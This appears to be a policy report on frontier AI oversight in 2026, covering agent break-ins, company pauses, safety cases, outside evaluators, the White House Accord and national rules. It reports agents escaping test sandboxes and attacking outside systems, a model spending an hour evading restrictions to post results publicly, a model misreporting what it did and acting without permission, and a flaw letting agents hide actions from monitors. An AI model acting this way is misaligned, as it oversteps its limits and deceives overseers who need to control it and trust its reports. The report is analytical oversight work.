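OpenAI also admitted that the models had fewer safeguards than its products and that its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done.

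Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If this account is right, the release schedule contributed to the harm even though the main model had no release date.

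### Other incidents

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. On 30 July, Anthropic said that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Frenkel and colleagues say OpenAI has had the most known incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

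Models can also cause incidents during ordinary work inside a company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent an hour getting around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed such behaviour. The company suspended internal access, built new tests from the failures it had seen and later restored limited access. The incident is a good reason to try a model on a small group of staff before giving it to customers, but the first people affected by such a trial may be outsiders who never agreed to it.

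### What the companies stopped

The incidents led both OpenAI and Anthropic to slow work on models that were not yet on sale.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Runs resumed one at a time under stricter controls |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests continued |
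| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The run restarted; some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations, and its higher-risk training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI resumed after 11 days |
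| Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's pause did not stop all research or product work. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the July attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The delay to research probably cost more, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

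The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October.

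OpenAI said the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. An agent might still find a difficult route, or use an easy one and be caught too late. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which should make both less likely.

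Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). She said it also went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI withheld this model because of how it behaved, whereas the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework mostly concern what a model can do. Considering behavior as well usefully extends testing before release. But the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model its customers wanted, because a model that misreports its work is also a poor product. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

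### A safety case before training

The safety case that Google DeepMind promises for internal review is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the method to safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* applied it to decisions about both developing and deploying a model.

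A small invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a developer wants to start a training run with 10,000 agents and presents this case:

- **Claim:** No agent will reach an outside computer without staff noticing.
- **Evidence:** In 300 trials, no agent escaped the sandbox. In a separate test, the monitor caught 99 of 100 planted escapes.
- **Assumption:** An agent that can escape is no better than others at hiding, and it will not help the others escape.

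Even 300 failed attempts cannot rule out a success rate of about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a common rule of thumb for the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, if each of the 10,000 agents tried once, about 100 would escape and the monitor would miss about one of them. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim even if the assumption holds. If agents skilled enough to escape are also good at hiding, and the monitor catches only half of them, it would miss about 50. If the first agent to escape shares its method, as agents did in July, many more could escape.

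METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

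On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the abilities of new models are harder to predict than the behaviour of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes the main steps:

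1. The training team explains how training methods, sandboxes and monitoring will keep the risk acceptable.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team replies.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.
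5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The fifth step might have helped most in 2026. A safety case written before July could have looked convincing because OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the late-May observations already contradicted the claim that agents were isolated. Under the new procedure, those observations should have led to a pause, provided the team that made them told the people responsible for the run.

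The proposal's title and main requirement concern training, but the July attack happened during a test. OpenAI has since widened its approach. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement does not appear to be automatic.

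### Which rules apply before release

Several existing rules cover some training or internal use, but each leaves a large gap.

| Rule | What it covers before release | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks must address internal use, and developers send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | A break-in that injures nobody is usually not a reportable incident |
| EU AI Act | Risks that arise during development | The research exclusion may exempt a model that is not on the market |
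| China's filing rules | Nothing, if the developer does not offer the model to the public | Internal research is exempt |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Officials can assess a model that is still in development | Participation is voluntary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for wide internal use at High, and during development at Critical | OpenAI decides which level a model has reached |

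OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the clearest voluntary commitment here, because it applies "irrespective of deployment plans". But the research model that led the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical. If the research model was also below Critical, the rule did not apply to it. A rating based on one agent's abilities could also underestimate what 700 agents can do together.

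OpenAI also reads the law cautiously on internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for California and the EU, applies the company's risk process to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they will get around human oversight.

### How outsiders would know

The public learned of the July attack because the victim detected it and chose to disclose it. No outsider would have witnessed an agent damaging only OpenAI's systems, or a dangerous training run that caused no harm.

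OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. METR could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

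A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to get the kind of access that American accident investigators have after a plane crash, required by law if necessary. METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legal duty would matter most when a company has something embarrassing to hide, because the company is then least likely to let investigators in voluntarily.

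Employees are the other main source. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, including by giving some to an outside review group. The researchers said they had acted within their roles. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without the evidence, but the dismissals may make staff more reluctant to talk to outside reviewers. SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover disclosures to a private group.

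### Whether a pause is a rule

OpenAI and Anthropic decided when their own pauses began and ended and what they covered. Critics can reasonably object that these were management decisions rather than rules, since nobody outside the companies could have required or extended the pauses. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before resigning, wrote that "the time for trial and error is over". According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

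OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. Its record since July supports that, and the pauses were expensive enough to be more than symbolic. But the objection still stands, because the company decides when it needs to slow down. Its new alert procedure is closer to a rule, because OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Outsiders have no regular way to check whether staff follow this procedure.

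Both companies also argue, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional pledge, that a developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before going further. Shared thresholds would answer this objection if someone other than the developers could enforce them. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

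## Outside assessors and the White House Accord, September to December 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused work on unreleased models, but outsiders had no regular way to check what the companies had stopped or why they had resumed. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let a team of outsiders work inside the company. On 29 September, six companies promised the White House to submit their safety controls to outside auditors or evaluators. By early December, METR staff were working at Anthropic, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups, and the six companies had until the end of the month to hire their auditors.

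### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called these outsiders "embedded evaluators". They would have ongoing access similar to an employee's, and would check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods and finished models produce the behaviour it intends. Embedding evaluators was the first step of a plan to slow AI progress. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. In the third, democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

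Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If several companies agreed to slow down together, so that none fell behind by pausing alone, each would need evidence that the others had done so. An evaluator who could see a company's training runs would provide better evidence than the company's public statements, but only if the company let the evaluator in.

Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

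### METR's team at Anthropic

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, citing Reuters, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

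Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see the six employees' work.

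Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

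The new access could make METR's reviews more thorough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report, including whether Anthropic had provided enough information to support its claims. The risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument, but is less likely than someone with access to internal systems to learn about a test the company left out.

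Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His warning about how much six people can examine is fair, but they can still find serious problems in the parts they do examine. A bigger difference is that a bank's regulator chooses the examiners and has legal powers over the bank, while Anthropic invited METR.

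### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the terms at length.

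| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its actions and monitoring records | OpenAI says reports will follow |
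| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; selected models, test results and safety-case documents | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A safety case for training would need similar claims. If Apollo found that one of the four claims was false, that would matter to a release decision even if OpenAI had chosen all of them.

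But Apollo's right to publish is limited. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

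Researchers quickly objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on the approved list, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to do so.

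OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It is right about the standards, but Altman had not made his promise conditional on them, and Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all after Altman's public commitment.

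Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the main facts come from the announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

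The most serious gap is that none of the four groups has the main job Amodei described, checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements may still produce better evidence than outsiders have had before. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Four months on a defined question should allow more careful work.

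Google does not appear to have announced a comparable programme. It has committed to outside testing by signing the European Code of Practice and now the White House Accord, but neither requires it to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

### The Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies committed themselves to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

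1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or access other systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** The company works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
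4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord goes further than the White House commitments of 2023 because it covers training and provides for outside checks of a company's controls as well as its models. But Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the European Code, have not signed the Accord.

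The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

Trump named Jay Clayton in October to head a Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, apparently the same body, met the signatories to agree on dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it had taken over. The milestones below combine the accounts in CNA (2026) and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

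| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for internal controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

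Because the Accord sets dates, anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap. The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The task force has so far brought the companies together and announced what they agreed. Neither account of the meeting mentions a power to inspect an auditor's work or penalise a company that misses a date.

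The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls. An industry group can write technical standards quickly because its members know how their systems work, but those members also have an interest in standards that all of them can already meet.

### What would make it an audit

An assessor investigates a risk, such as whether a model would deceive its developer, and may follow the evidence in an unexpected direction. An auditor reports whether a company complied with a stated standard. A company can pass an audit and still have a dangerous model if the standard omits the danger. An assessor can find that danger, but the finding doesn't necessarily show that the company broke a rule.

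*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines auditing broadly to include both verifying a developer's safety claims and comparing its practices with relevant standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level means readers can place more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether favourable or not. OpenAI's agreements of six weeks to four months seem closer to the lowest level. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic is stronger in this respect, but Anthropic still decides what counts as architecture and therefore what METR cannot see.

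The Accord is weak on all four things an audit needs to reliably catch a careless developer: a standard, access, independence and a consequence for failure.

The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company could design a weak monitor, show that it works as designed, and pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method. The minimum internal standards are due a month after companies hire their auditors, so an auditor may start work before there is much to check. The auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice. California will forbid registered auditors from doing this starting in 2029.

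The companies did not specify in the four layers what the outsider may see. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, and 10 of them show that staff ignored an important alert. An auditor who reads 100 records chosen at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10 (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the company chooses the 100 records, the chance could be zero. An auditor therefore needs the right to choose its own sample even more than it needs to read everything.

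The auditor must be "independent", but the signatories did not define the word in that commitment. Anthropic's own programme bars evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. A definition would help in cases like Goodfire's. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but anyone writing an audit rule would have to decide whether a company should qualify if its client recently tried to buy it.

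If the auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The committee has no deadline, and the signatories did not promise to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model until the fault is fixed. A company that ignored its auditor could face embarrassment, or perhaps a lawsuit for misleading the public about its compliance, but only if someone outside the company found out. Those are real risks for companies preparing to sell shares.

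Illinois's mandatory audits, which begin in 2028, will be stronger on the first and last points, because the auditor will check compliance with a law and the public will receive a summary.

### Paying, choosing and setting the scope

Critics of both the embedded programmes and the Accord worry that a developer can choose an outsider it expects to be lenient. Experts told Reuters that this concern applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The developer may also pay the outsider and decide which questions to ask.

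Companies pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But accountants work to common standards and need a professional licence, which they can lose. Frontier AI auditing has little of this yet. Payment also matters less if the developer cannot choose its auditor. New York will charge large developers for its new AI office, but they will not appoint its officials. If developers similarly paid into a fund for auditors and someone else assigned them, this would remove much of the conflict of interest without using taxpayers' money.

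Defenders of the present arrangements can argue that few groups have the skill to examine a frontier model, and that developers are unlikely to open their systems to someone they don't trust. Waiting for a perfect standard could also mean no outside scrutiny during a dangerous period. These are good reasons to start with negotiated agreements, but weaker reasons to let developers keep control over staff interviews or the sample of records, because an outsider could choose whom to question and still protect trade secrets under a binding confidentiality agreement.

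Using several assessors helps a little. If Apollo, METR and Transluce all found problems with OpenAI's monitoring, the company would find it hard to dismiss their findings. But if OpenAI gives each group a separate question, they cannot check one another's conclusions, and there may be nobody with a complete view. An official body could set a common scope. The obvious American candidate, CAISSI, is short of money and has stopped publishing its results on American models.

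### Whether an outsider can delay a release

No outside assessor can veto a release, and the Accord does not give auditors that power. A release would be delayed only if the developer's management or board read a finding and decided to wait.

This is most likely to happen in the board committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Under the Accord, such a committee would also hear from people who do not report to the managers planning the launch. Directors who let a launch proceed after a written warning could find it hard to defend themselves later. That gives an auditor some influence, though less than an official who can refuse a licence.

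Timing limits this influence. Developers have recently released models every few weeks, while Transluce's first assessment takes six weeks and Apollo's takes four months. By the time either group reports, OpenAI may already have launched the model or started training its successor. METR's work on a training run could be more useful before launch, if the run produces a model that OpenAI intends to sell. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will cover how test results affect release decisions and could show outsiders whether a bad result has ever changed one.

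Amodei has asked for more than the Accord provides. In June he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared this to the way American aviation officials inspect aircraft. His five November principles for legislation include embedded evaluators, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that he regards all five as a minimum. A law could require every developer to admit evaluators and stop it from choosing lenient ones. But to delay a release, the law would also have to specify which findings are serious enough and who must act on them.

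## One model followed through the main jurisdictions, December 2026

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has trained a closed model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model is unusually good at hacking. The company has signed the European Code of Practice. It plans to release the model to vetted partners on 1 December 2026 and to the general public on 15 December.

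The model will cross the EU's compute threshold 5% of the way through training and California's halfway through. The company knows this from its plans, so its two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission could pass before training starts.

Several other deadlines depend on the partner launch. US officials can review the model for up to 30 days before partners get it, so the company would offer it to the officials on 1 November. California treats giving a third party access as deployment, so the company must publish its risk report by 1 December. If any partner will use the model in Europe, the company probably also has to approve its safety framework by 17 November and send the AI Office a Model Report by 1 December. A compliance team that planned around the public launch on 15 December could miss the California and European deadlines.

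| | Who must be told, and when | Required tests | What the company must publish | Who can delay or stop the model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nobody by law; in practice, security agencies from 1 November | None by law; a classified hacking benchmark if the company takes part | Nothing | The Commerce Department, by an export order | None for declining the review; criminal and civil penalties for breaking an export order |
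| California | Office of Emergency Services: risk from internal use, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Assessments of catastrophic risk, by methods the company chooses | Safety framework; risk report by 1 December | No official directly | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU | Commission: two weeks after the company knows the model will qualify; AI Office: Model Report by release | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing | Summary of training content | The Commission, by restricting access to the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
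| UK | Nobody by law; UK AISI by agreement | None | Nothing | No official under any AI law | None |
| China | The internet regulator, before a public launch | The provider's own tests, mainly for forbidden content | Nothing; the regulator lists approved services | The regulator, including by leaving the file open | Suspension, or blocking of a foreign service |

The company would probably skip China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their own chatbots. Of the other four jurisdictions, the EU has the strongest powers written specifically for AI. Its two limits on fines, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with about that turnover would be only just large enough for California's main duties, but it could face a European fine about 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

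New York's act will apply to the model 17 days after its public launch and cut the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. The state has already begun registering the companies the act covers, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must also report security incidents involving their models to federal officials, according to The Straits Times. No federal AI statute requires this, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report.

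In theory, the company could also decline the US review. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), from an Indian policy newsletter, gives two reasons to doubt it would. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable.

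### The same model with one fact changed

If the company published the weights, officials anywhere who wanted to stop the model would have to act before the upload, when they might not yet have the company's final test results. California would require the same report, and the model would be too advanced to qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions. China's filing rules would apply only to someone who used the weights to build a service for the public in China.

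If the company restricted the model to vetted users, its duties in California would stay the same, as would its duties in the EU if any of those users were there. China's rules would no longer apply because they cover services for the public. In Britain, the company could launch without showing AISI the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

If the company used the model only internally, most of the duties would not apply. It would not have to publish a risk report in California, but it would still have to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, it could argue that the research exclusion covers the model. China exempts internal research, Britain has no rule on it, and the American review remains voluntary.

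No Chinese company appears to have trained a model with this much compute. One obstacle is a set of American rules from 16 November that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China opposed these rules. A Chinese company that did train such a model would have to file before offering a chatbot in China. Under China's draft export controls, it would also need a licence to release the weights abroad.

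The EU's duties would apply to the Chinese company as they do to an American one. California's thresholds also apply regardless of nationality, but the state might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office. Washington could not make the company submit the model for review, but it could pressure American firms that hosted the model.

### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and operates its AI, set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. 김 explains that a system is covered only if it meets three conditions:

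- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The invented model meets the first condition and almost certainly the second. Its hacking ability means it probably meets the third, but the company could dispute that. Because the act requires all three, it doesn't burden a large but harmless model. It also misses a dangerous model trained with less compute, which the European Commission could designate based on its capabilities.

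The company can launch without the minister's approval. The minister can order it to correct or stop a violation, and ignoring such an order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A fine is unlikely for now because the government set aside the first year for guidance rather than enforcement. Frederico Costa, who works on AI policy at Amazon Web Services, called this "the right order" in 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The guidance year gives companies time to learn the rules, but the act has not yet been tested against a developer that refuses to comply.

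Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, is mainly meant to promote research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can study harmful cases and give advice. The law sets no fines and does not require companies to submit models, so the company could launch without filing anything. Officials would have to rely on the company's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the government.

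India relies on existing laws and voluntary measures. Its AI governance guidelines, published by the electronics ministry in November 2025, do not propose a separate AI statute for now. In March 2024, the ministry tried a much stricter approach, telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. On paper, the requirement was closer to a licence than anything in the American executive order, although its legal force was doubtful.

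### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August and found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government did not find out until September.

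On 10 November, the government announced that it would make safety duties compulsory for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government has not published a draft bill, a start date or thresholds for the companies and models covered.

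These duties would form part of the Australian AI Standards, which the government announced in July in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, so the invented model would face none of these duties in December.

The duty to allow evaluation could be stronger than the European Code's, which lets developers skip outside evaluation before release if they can justify it. If the evaluation had to finish before launch, the duty would come close to a licence. Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people with the necessary skills would come from.

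The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the breach. One is to consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and hacking by AI agents within a set time. Such a rule would be broader than California's, which would probably not cover the Medicare breach because nobody was hurt. But if the time limit ran from when the company learned of an incident, as it does in Europe, the government would not have heard about the breach until August, about two months after it happened, even with a 24-hour limit.

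The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that takes no reasonable steps to avoid harm its model causes. This could discourage full reports, since a company that fears prosecution may write down as little as possible. The review recommended exploring protections for those who report, but Piper Alderman notes that the announcement included no limit on how officials could use the information. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law. They acknowledged that, without one, reporting to the government was voluntary.

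### Britain still has no statute

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election, but the government has not introduced a bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's update on AI that month listed no frontier AI bill.

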